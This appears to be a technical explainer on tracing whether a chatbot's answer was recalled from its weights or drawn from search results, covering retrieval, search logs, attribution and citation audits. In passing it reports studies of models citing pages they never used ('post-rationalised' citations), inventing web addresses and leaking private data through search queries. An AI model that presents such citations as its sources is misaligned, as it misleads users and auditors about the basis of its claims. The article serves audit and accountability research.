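# Finding out where a language model's answer came from: answers recalled from memory and answers built on retrieved sources

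## The two origins of an answer and the record each leaves

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A fact in a chatbot's answer can come from two places. Training may have stored it in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token comes next. An answer based on such facts is called parametric, because weights are also known as parameters. The fact may instead come from a document that software fetched while the model was answering and added to the model's input. An answer based on such documents is called retrieved.

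Readers often cannot tell whether a model looked up an answer or recalled it. The difference matters a lot to someone who has to check the answer later, because a lookup leaves behind queries, pages and citations, while recall leaves only the question and the answer.

### How training puts a fact into the weights

During training, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. A sentence about the Eiffel Tower, like any other, changes a great many weights by tiny amounts. No step stores a fact as a labelled entry. *Facts in Stats* (2025), summarising earlier work, describes knowledge as building up through many such small updates, which fade unless the training text repeats the fact.

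Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised account of how a model recalls a stored fact. Suppose the model has to continue the words "Michael Jordan plays". It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and certain directions in the vector space represent properties, or features. One component copies the "Michael" feature to the position of "Jordan". A feed-forward layer, the part of the network that works on one position at a time, combines the "Michael" and "Jordan" features into a single feature for the person. The layer's second weight matrix then adds associated features such as "plays basketball", and another component copies these to the position of "plays", making "basketball" the likely next token.

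The arithmetic of that second matrix is simple. If x_i is the strength of feature i, and w_i is the row of weights attached to it, the output is

y = Σ_i x_i · w_i

The name Michael Jordan only activates a feature. When that feature is strong, its row dominates the sum, so the output is mostly the associations that training stored in that row.

Real models spread each feature over many neurons, and Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) state in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that no single parameter encodes a fact. Researchers also disagree about where facts are stored. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) placed them in the middle feed-forward layers and devised a way to rewrite one such layer so that a model would associate Seattle's Space Needle with Paris. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of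 Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) suspects that the attention weights, which move information between positions, matter more than that account implies.

An auditor doesn't need to settle that dispute, because on either view the weights don't record where an association came from. The association between "Eiffel Tower" and "1889" has no author, title or web address attached, and thousands of sentences may have contributed to it. The weights also don't mark whether it is true. Beckmann prefers the term "feature recall" to "factual recall" partly because the associations can be wrong, and a model recalls wrong ones by the same process as right ones. Recall tends to be better for famous subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links the quality of recall to the size of the model and to how much of the training data concerns the topic.

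### How a passage reaches the model

The terms researchers still use for the two origins go back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They called the weights of their text generator parametric memory and a searchable index of Wikipedia non-parametric memory. A few slightly earlier systems had combined the two, but this paper turned the idea into a general method and named it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

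Their system cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One network turned each passage z into a vector d(z), and a second turned the question x into a vector q(x). The retriever scored every passage by the inner product of the two vectors, so that passages close in meaning to the question scored high, and kept the best few (five or ten during training). The system then joined each of these to the question and gave the pair to the generator. In one of the paper's two variants, the probability of an answer y is

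p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the passages kept. The first factor measures how well a passage matches the question, and the second how probable the generator makes the answer with that passage in view. Most current systems skip the sum. They put several passages into the context together (the context is everything in the model's input when it answers) and let the model write with all of them in view.

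Nobody can read a model's weights the way they read text. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the index is raw text, so a person can read it and edit it to change what the system draws on.

Plain RAG fetches passages for every question before the model generates any text. With a search tool, the model's output triggers the search. The application's developer lists the tool in the request to the model. The model can then produce a short structured request with the tool's name and a query, instead of an answer. Software outside the model runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model then produces either another query or an answer with citations. In the version OpenAI describes to developers, some models can also open a page and search within it.

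### One question, answered twice

Take the question "What year did the Eiffel Tower open?"

When a language model answers from memory, the words "Eiffel Tower" in a question activate stored associations, and the model produces "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" without any step taking place outside it.

When the model answers by searching, it first writes a query, such as "Eiffel Tower opening date". The search engine returns several pages, and a passage on one of them gives 1889 as the year the tower opened to the public. With that passage in its context, the model writes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" and attaches a link.

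The two sentences are identical, but only the lookup leaves the auditor a search trace, which includes the queries, the pages returned and opened, the text sent to the model, and the times.

| What the auditor looks for | Answered from memory | Answered by search |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Both | Both |
| Sign of a lookup | No entry, which is informative only if the log is complete | An entry for each search |
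| Query | None | "Eiffel Tower opening date", with a time |
| Pages | None | Addresses and titles of the pages returned, and of any the model opened |
| Text in the context | The question and any standing instructions | The same, plus the fetched passages |
| Citation | Usually none; if there is one, it too came from the weights | A link, sometimes with the words relied on |
| What a rerun can vary | The wording of the question | The wording, the query, and which passages the model sees |

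The right-hand column describes a full trace, which outsiders seldom get. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, developers receive the text of the result pages encrypted, along with up to 150 unencrypted characters of each cited passage. OpenAI separates the links shown in an answer from the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is usually longer.

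### Why a searching model may still answer from memory

A language model with a search tool switched on may still answer without searching. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude searches when a question depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it depends on stable knowledge, such as established facts. The year the Eiffel Tower opened is an established fact, so a user who asks Claude for it with search available should expect an answer from the weights.

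Small changes can reverse the model's decision about whether to search. Anthropic lists an explicit request to look something up as one trigger for a search, and the developer's instructions can make searches more or less frequent. OpenAI also lets the model choose, and one of its sample prompts is almost the same question with an added instruction to cite the source. These are tendencies at best, since the sample response in Anthropic's documentation shows a search for the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date, even though birth dates do not change. So an auditor cannot infer from the product's settings that the model looked something up, or from the kind of question that it answered from memory.

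A model can also have a document in its context without having run a search for the current question. Anthropic lets developers place passages in the user's message, which requires no tool call, and results fetched earlier in a conversation stay in the context for later turns. If the user next asks how tall the tower is, the model may take the height from a page it fetched to find the date.

Even when a model runs a search, its answer rarely comes entirely from what it retrieved. In the formula of Lewis and colleagues, every term of the sum includes θ, the generator's weights, so no answer comes from a passage alone. Some of this is trivial, since the model needs its weights to read English and to work out that "it" in a passage refers to the tower. But the weights can also supply content. When the system of Lewis and colleagues wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, a retrieved passage steered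 it towards the title *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of the title, the passage's influence dropped away, and the generator could finish the title from its own weights. In a longer answer, the source can change from sentence to sentence. A web page might supply the opening year, and the model's memory the remark that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, while a single link at the end of the paragraph appears to cover both. "Parametric" and "retrieved" are therefore safer as labels for single claims than for whole answers.

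Sometimes the model's weights and the retrieved page disagree, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. In the Eiffel Tower example they agree, which in a way makes the auditor's job harder, because either one alone would have been enough to produce "1889".

### Support and cause

Someone who asks "Where did 1889 come from?" may want a source that supports the claim, or may want to know what made the model produce it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, noticed that two research communities were using "attribution" for these two things, and called the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

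Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a claim. Depending on how strict the test is, the claim must match the source word for word, paraphrase it, or follow from it. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the claim, so the same sources would corroborate it if another model or a person had written it.

Contributive attribution finds the sources that caused a particular model to make a claim, by comparing what the model said with what it would have said without them. Worledge and colleagues apply it to training documents, where a document contributed if a model trained without it would have answered differently. This requires deciding which differences count. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. On one of their tests, a document contributed if the answer without it would have been "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would have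 been "3,475,000 meters", which has the same content.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the contributive sense to passages in the context. The comparison takes far less compute here because it doesn't require training a second model. One deletes a passage and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. A claim that came from training should therefore not trace back to any passage.

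A passage can cause a claim without supporting it, as when a model misreads the passage and states something false that perhaps no source supports. A passage can also support a claim without causing it, as when a page in the context gives the year 1889 but the model produces the date from its weights. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) also distinguishes between the text of a passage contributing to an answer and the knowledge in it contributing. Deleting the page may well leave the answer "1889" unchanged, which could mean that the page was irrelevant, or that it was relevant and the weights held the same fact.

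### Four questions in order

An audit of an answer with a citation on it can proceed through four questions.

1. Did the model search? The search trace settles this where there is one. The auditor should also ask whether any document reached the context by another route, such as a passage the developer supplied or a page left over from an earlier turn.
2. Does the cited source exist? A model can compose a plausible title, author and web address from its weights alone. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, note that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no retrieval, commonly did so.
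3. Does it support the claim? Somebody, or some program, has to read the source. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a page that only praises the city's night-life. The page is real and on topic, and it supports nothing.
4. Did it produce the claim? This is the contributive question, and reading will not answer it. The auditor has to change what the model sees and run it again, or examine its internal activity.

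Anyone with a browser can investigate the second and third questions, but the first requires a log and the fourth requires access to the model. A "no" to an early question also changes what the later answers mean. If no document reached the context, no cited page can have produced the claim while the model was answering, even if the page is real and supports the claim. For example, a link to a genuine history of the Eiffel Tower is only further reading if the model answered without looking anything up.

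Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. A citation can meet the first two conditions but fail the third if the model produces the answer from its weights and then cites a retrieved page that agrees with it. They call such a citation "post-rationalised", and it looks the same on the screen as a faithful one.

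## Establishing whether the model searched, and what to log

An auditor with a complete search trace can tell in a minute whether the model searched. Most of the work is getting the trace and deciding how far to trust it.

### Matching the answer to the trace

The check has four steps.

1. Obtain the trace, ideally as the raw response from the provider's API (the interface through which a developer's software sends requests to a model).
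2. Confirm that whatever counts as the sign of a search really is one.
3. Match each citation to a page in the trace. Note whether the model opened that page, only saw it in a list of results, or never received it.
4. Go through the answer claim by claim and mark every claim that has no logged page behind it.

Developers get some form of trace with each response, but ordinary chatbot users mostly don't. Researchers have found ways around this. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The histories included the queries, search results and cited addresses. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the stream of data that ChatGPT's website sends while it produces an answer. For one version of ChatGPT, that stream lacked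 the queries in 261 of 1,600 runs.

Skipping the second step has already led to a faulty record in one study. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested whether five commercial models search when they should. Their software recorded a search by Gemini whenever the response contained at least one candidate answer, which every response did. Gemini therefore appeared to have searched on all 400 questions, and they had to leave it out of their comparisons. They couldn't repair the record because they had not stored the raw responses. A quick check is to send the model one question that needs no search and one that it cannot answer without searching, and see whether the flag changes.

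Addresses need some cleaning before citations can be matched to pages, because one page can have several addresses. Jiang and colleagues removed the leading "www.", trailing slashes and known tracking codes before comparing. Removing everything after the question mark is riskier, because some sites use that part to identify the page. If a cited address still matches nothing in the trace, the model may have recalled it from training or made it up.

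The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong, because a claim without a citation didn't necessarily come from memory. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had a model judge whether any page from the search implied each one. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. A further 15% to 20% or more had no support in any returned page. Only these unsupported claims are good candidates for claims from memory, and some could be misclassified because a page changed before the researchers fetched it. They were also the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, against 3.47 for claims directly followed by a supporting citation.

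### The attribution gap

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to compare logs with citations at scale. It uses data from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two models and compare the answers. After cleaning, the data contained 13,929 answers to about 7,000 queries from March and April 2025. The answers came from 11 search-enabled models in three families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar.

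They defined the attribution gap of an answer as

gap = (distinct pages in the search log) − (distinct pages the answer cites)

and counted a citation only if its page was in the log.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Answers with no page in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
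| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Overall, 15.6% of answers had no logged page, although search was available for all of them. These answers have a gap of zero, so a model can score perfectly on this measure by answering everything from memory. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without the no-search rate.

Strauss and colleagues don't believe GPT-4o's apparently excellent score, because about 7% of the pages it cited were missing from its own logs. Either the model cited those pages from memory, or OpenAI trimmed the logs before sharing them. They favour the second explanation, and suspect that the logs listed little beyond the pages the model cited. If they are right, the 24% figure is also in doubt, because the model may have run undisclosed searches for some answers with empty logs.

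There could also be an error in the other direction, because Strauss and colleagues assume that every logged page was relevant and that the model read it. They call the gap "ecosystem exploitation" because publishers get no credit for pages that a model uses. But search engines return many pages that contribute nothing to an answer, and those pages don't need a citation.

All 11 models are now obsolete, and OpenAI's interface has changed. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) sent 651 questions to the small model gpt-5.4-nano 13 times, finishing in October 2026. The API listed an average of 26 pages per question, of which the model cited 3. All 22,315 cited addresses were on the list. With GPT-4o, the medians were 2 pages listed and 2 cited, and some citations were missing from the log. The longer lists are consistent with the old logs being incomplete, but they can't prove it because the model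 has changed too.

The share of search results cited still varies widely between companies. In the donated chats, Amani and colleagues found that DeepSeek cited 34.1% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 19.9%, ChatGPT 13.3% and Grok 1.8%. At most about 5% of the cited addresses came from outside the search results, so nearly all citations can now be matched to the log.

Answers with no citation seem to have become rarer, at least on questions that call for sources. They made up 7.2% of 112,000 answers from ten search-enabled models in *Verified Misguidance* (2026). In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) found a similar share, 7.3%, for mental-health questions put to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview. But *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which ChatGPT didn't search in 57.8% of runs.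 Probably no single rate is worth quoting, because rates depend so much on the questions and the settings.

The survey also warns against dropping the runs without a search before calculating anything. For a given page,

Pr(cited) = Pr(search) × Pr(retrieved | search) × Pr(cited | retrieved)

Suppose a model searches on half of all runs, retrieves the page in 40% of those searches, and cites it in half of the runs that retrieve it. The page is then cited in 10% of all answers, but anyone who discards the runs without a search will report 20%.

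### What makes a model search

Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their APIs. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

Some of this variation comes from the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation. Amani and colleagues tested this by swapping instructions between OpenAI models. The model o4-mini searched on 634 prompts under its own instructions and on 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts under its own instructions and on only 169 under o4-mini's. The instructions therefore matter, but most of the difference between these two models comes from the models themselves.

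The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. Half of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's 400 questions concerned news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which, as far as the researchers knew, the models could not have seen in training. The other half concerned widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. This difference seems to reflect partly the models' judgement about what they knew and partly the wording of the news questions, over half of which contained a word such as "recent" or a year such as 2025. The two models searched on 98% to 99% of the news questions with such a cue and 77% to 82% of those without one.

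Mistral Small searched too little. It looked up only 20% of the news questions, and it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. On 90 of the 152 questions it didn't look up, it chose "not enough information", even though its search tool could have supplied the information. Its instructions did discourage searching except for current or obscure facts. Because of a bug, GPT-5 mini never received that instruction, so the comparison between the two models isn't quite fair.

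Asking for sources can change whether the model searches. When Nguyen and colleagues ran their questions through OpenAI's API, gpt-5.4-mini searched 12.1% of the time, and when they added "List your sources", it searched 88.4% of the time. An auditor who gets an answer without a citation will naturally ask again and request a source. The second answer may well come from a search, but it is almost no evidence of where the first one came from.

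Models can also search too much. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing to search when it no longer improves the outcome. They built a set of 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"). Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, the share of questions that models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Retrieved text apparently leads models to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

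To measure the waste, they calculate a cost per correct response:

cost per correct response = Σ (g + 0.25·x + 500·s) / (number of correct responses)

Here g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number of tokens in its input, and s is the number of searches. The weights are based on typical prices. Declining an unanswerable question counts as correct. The average cost doubled with search, from 382 to 765. As o4-mini searched more, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while the cost kept rising.

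Because models can over-search, a search in the trace doesn't show an auditor that the model lacked the fact. In Amani and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to search on 825 prompts. Its answers to those prompts scored 3.29 out of 5 for factuality with search, and 3.41 when the researchers switched search off. At least some of the answers it gave after searching could have come from the weights, even though the log lists many pages.

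### What a sufficient log contains

| Entry | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Every query, in order | Nobody can tell what the model looked for |
| The time of each step | The auditor can't tell whether a page was already out of date when the model saw it |
| The address requested, and the final address after any redirect | A genuine citation may fail to match the log |
| A copy of the text the model received | A later edit to the page can make a sound citation look false, or a false one sound |
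| The passages that reached the context, in order | Pages that the search merely returned look like pages the model read |
| Versions of the model, its standing instructions and the search index | A rerun tests a different system |

Rerunning the question is a poor substitute for any of these. *What Drives AI Citations?* compared pairs of runs on the same day and found that ChatGPT's queries overlapped by only 2.7% and its cited pages by 15%. Searching Google is also a poor substitute, since 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. The model may also become unavailable. Jiang and colleagues lost access to two versions of ChatGPT before they finished collecting runs.

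The copy of the text matters most, because web pages change. In August 2026, for example, Walters, Chen and Toni (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes and cited an out-of-date article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

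Suppose PayPal had updated the article a week later. An auditor who followed the link in September would have found Lores's name in it and concluded that Luna had contradicted its own source, when Luna had repeated what it was shown. A later edit can also hide a bad citation. If a model states a fact from memory and cites a page that doesn't mention it, and the site's owner then adds the fact, the citation will look correct.

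*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends recording a hash of the retrieved content where possible. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the hash. An auditor can use it to confirm that a saved copy matches what the model received, but not to recover the text if nobody saved a copy. Strauss and colleagues propose giving each page a stable identifier, typically a hash of its address. This makes citations easier to match, but the identifier stays the same even if the page's content changes.

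The copy should be of what the model received, which is often not the whole page. Search results include short extracts called snippets, and Luna answered from these alone in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations identical search results, the share answered from snippets alone ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Answers from snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. This is only a correlation, and questions about sport account for much of it. Still, an auditor who has the full page but not the snippet could easily blame the model for overlooking a sentence it never received.

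The log should also record the order of the passages. *What Drives AI Citations?* tested the model behind ChatGPT with eight sources in every rotation. The model cited the same source 60% of the time when that source came first and 43% when it came last. The model behind Gemini showed no such preference.

### What the search interfaces return

OpenAI's API returns a separate entry for each search and each page opened. Search entries usually include the queries. Each citation includes the source's URL and title, and the citation's location in the answer. According to *What Drives AI Citations?*, Google's interface returns the queries and the sources that Gemini used, but not a ranked list of everything it found. Perplexity's Sonar retrieves pages for every request, so an auditor doesn't need to establish whether it searched.

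OpenAI and Google don't give the developer the full text that the model received, and Anthropic returns it encrypted. The developer can fetch each page as soon as its URL arrives, but the site may serve a slightly different version, and the fetched page won't show which snippet the model received.

Running the search oneself is more reliable. For their controlled tests, Walters and colleagues built a fixed list of ten results for each fact and gave the models tools to search it, open pages and find text in them. They therefore knew exactly what text was available to each model. A company that needs auditable answers can do much the same by connecting the model to its own search tool and saving each passage the tool returns.

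API traces are also weak evidence of what the same company's consumer chatbot did, so checking a chatbot's answer requires the chatbot's own record of it. Nguyen and colleagues found no citations in 49.7% of gpt-5.4-mini's API responses, compared with 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, though they couldn't confirm which model the free chatbot used. Jiang and colleagues tried to predict which pages ChatGPT would cite by combining results from OpenAI's API with five pages of Google results. This recovered 28.3% and 26.2% of the cited URLs for the two versions they tested.

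### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These rules do not cover a general chatbot that answers questions about the Eiffel Tower.

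The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, the Act won't guarantee a usable search trace. Article 12 requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but leaves most of the detail open. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, where the logs must include the database searched and the input that led to a match. No comparable rule requires the operator of a language model that searches to save the pages it read.

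Courts can require more, but only for the case in front of them. In May 2025, in copyright suits brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's obligation to keep new logs ended that September, and in November the judge ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Such an order can stop a company from deleting records, but it can't recover a web page snapshot that the company never took. It may also preserve chats that users thought they had deleted, which matters because logs can also become evidence of misuse.

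### What the queries give away

A search sends words from a private conversation to another company, and those words may come from earlier messages as well as the user's latest one. Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the terms in the first queries from ChatGPT and other chatbots to the conversation history, compared with 30% to the latest prompt.

In 2025 the web analyst Jason Packer noticed what looked like whole ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which Google searches led to their pages. Some of the prompts were personal, and strangers who ran websites could read them. Ars Technica reported his findings in November 2025, and OpenAI said it had fixed a fault that affected how a small number of search queries were routed.

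Short, harmless-looking queries can leak information too. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 chains of questions. Most of the chains require an agent (a model that works through a task in steps, using tools) to combine a company's private documents with public web pages. A second model saw only the agent's web queries and tried to work out what was in the documents. In one example, the agent searches twice for the growth in a grocery chain's online traffic in 2020, then searches for something else that involves the figure 15%. The second model can infer that traffic grew by 15%.

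With the small model Qwen3-4B as the agent, the spy recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Telling the agent not to leak anything lowered this to 25.5%, mainly because the agent then searched less. Training it only to answer better raised the rate to 51.8%. These figures come from a stress test in which the spy saw every query in order, with no other traffic mixed in, and the company documents were synthetic.

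Gurung and colleagues got much better results by penalising leaks during training. A small classifier estimates P, the probability that a set of queries reveals something private. Each new batch of queries, w, carries two possible penalties:

- for what it reveals alone, max(0, P(w) − 0.5);
- for what it adds to earlier queries, max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5)), where W is the recent run of queries including w.

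The agent receives the larger of the two penalties. After this training, leaks fell to 6.5% of tasks, and the share of question chains that the agent answered completely rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. It still searched more often than the untrained model, but it named the company less often and included fewer exact figures. Adding a filter that strips every name from the queries cut leaks to 1.1%, but it also lowered the share of chains answered completely to 52.6%.

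The log itself still needs protection. A trace detailed enough for an audit contains all the queries that the spy worked from, and often the private passages as well, so the operator has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it. If a filter rewrites the queries, the log should include the version that reached the search engine, because it determined which pages came back.

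## Checking that the cited source exists and supports the claim

If the search trace lists the cited address, the auditor can go straight to reading the page. Otherwise, the auditor has to find out whether the page ever existed.

### Live, stale and invented addresses

When a link doesn't load, the page may have disappeared or the model may have made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tells these cases apart with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages.

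1. Request the address. If a page loads, the address is live.
2. If the request fails, look the address up in the archive. If there is a copy from any date, the page once existed and the address is stale.
3. If the archive has no copy, count the address as invented.

They didn't count a "403" error as a failure, because it usually means that the site blocks automated visitors.

The test covered about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the addresses failed to load, and 3.0% to 13.3% of all addresses counted as invented. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search many times and write a long report. Across these two, 10.7% of addresses counted as invented, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a single round of search.

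That gap comes almost entirely from Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. So the data don't show that deep research in general leads to more invented addresses.

The split between stale and invented links can also suggest how a system gets its addresses. About 65% of the failed links from OpenAI's agent were stale, as one would expect from a real search over a slightly outdated index. The archive had no copy of any of the roughly 110 failed links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models. Rao and colleagues think these models may have generated addresses without taking them from search results, but they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it.

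The test's weak point is that the Wayback Machine's archive is incomplete. If a real page disappears before it is archived, the test counts its address as invented. Rao and colleagues nevertheless call their rates lower bounds, mainly because they left out ambiguous errors that could include more dead links. But when they opened 600 ambiguous addresses in a real browser, 89% led to working or merely blocked pages, so there can't be many dead links among them. The true rate of invention could be somewhat higher or lower than the one they report. A missing archive copy is reason to suspect that a particular address was invented, but it doesn't prove it.

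They also gave the test to three models as a tool, so they could check their links and replace bad ones before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of failing links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final rates look slightly too low, because the paper's detailed results still class 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, and the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of each model's links. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, benefited less. It ran the check but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

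Invented links are probably rarer in newer search products, although models that answer without searching still make up references. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that only one of the 2,159 links they checked for GPT-5.4 failed. That fits the earlier finding that gpt-5.4-nano cited only addresses from its search results. Checking that a link works is a weak test, though, because any page that loads will pass.

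### Splitting an answer into claims

The auditor next has to compare the page with each claim in the answer separately, because the page may support only some of them.

The standard method comes from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark called ALCE. ALCE treats each sentence as one statement. Many later audits check smaller units, because a sentence can contain several facts. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) uses a language model to split each answer into claims with one fact each. The model also replaces pronouns with names, so that "It opened in 1889" becomes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" and a checker can judge the claim on its own.

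Splitting an answer into claims introduces its own errors. Two annotators checked 1,379 claims that Xu and colleagues' model had extracted from 100 answers. They found only 24 faulty claims, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. Nobody checks the facts that the model misses, so an unsupported statement can go undetected.

### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE scores an answer's citations on recall and precision. Citation recall is the share of the answer's statements that are fully supported by their cited passages. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

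Both scores rely on an entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text implies another. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the checker decides that passage P implies statement s, and 0 if not. Let C be the set of passages cited for s, joined into one text. Then

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

A citation c in that set counts as irrelevant if it fails to support the statement alone and the other citations manage without it:

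φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. The answer's recall is the average recall of its statements, and its precision is the average precision of its citations.

Suppose a model writes five claims about the Eiffel Tower, with six citations to pages A to F.

| Claim | Cited | What the cited pages contain | Recall | Precision |
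|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It opened in 1889 | A | A gives the year | 1 | A: 1 |
| 2. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for a world's fair | B, C | B names the company, C mentions the fair | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| 3. It is 330 metres tall | D, E | D gives the height, E describes the view | 1 | D: 1, E: 0 |
| 4. It was the world's tallest structure until 1930 | F | F lists ticket prices | 0 | F: 0 |
| 5. Its original permit ran for 20 years | None | – | 0 | – |

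Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Pages B and C both score 1 because claim 2 needs both. Page E scores 0 because page D is enough for claim 3. Claim 5 is true, but it scores 0 because it has no citation.

The definition doesn't penalize redundant citations. If D and E both gave the height, both would score 1, even though either alone would be enough. Gao and colleagues allowed this because people often cite several sources for an important claim, and readers may like having more than one.

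### Audits of search products

Xu and colleagues studied AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches, and Google showed an Overview for 7,583 of them. They split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to compare each claim with the text of all the pages its Overview cited.

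The cited pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims and loosely supported another 4.4%. The remaining 11.0% were unsupported, mostly because they appeared in none of the cited pages (7.0% of all claims). A cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. In one contradiction, an Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its source described a flyby.

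The 11.0% rate of unsupported claims is probably too high. Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages support every unsupported claim that could rest on them, the rate falls to about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the rate. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, apparently because Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live data feeds, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them.

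*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of products and found much worse results. In August 2025, the researchers put 303 questions to nine search products and deep research agents. Of these questions, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

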